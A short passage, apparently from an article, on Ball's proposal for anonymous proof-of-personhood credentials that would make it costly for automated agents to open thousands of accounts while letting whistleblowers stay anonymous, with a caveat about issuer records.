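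Ball proposes a credential that shows that a human opened an account without revealing who. People could sell or lend their credentials, so a few rogue agents would still get through. But if each person could use theirs for only one account on a website, an agent that wanted 10,000 accounts would have to find 10,000 sellers. At a hypothetical price of $20 each, the credentials would cost $200,000. A whistleblower would need only one account and could keep it anonymous. That anonymity depends on the issuer being unable to see where people use their credentials. If the issuer keeps a record of their use, a government could demand it or a thief could steal it.
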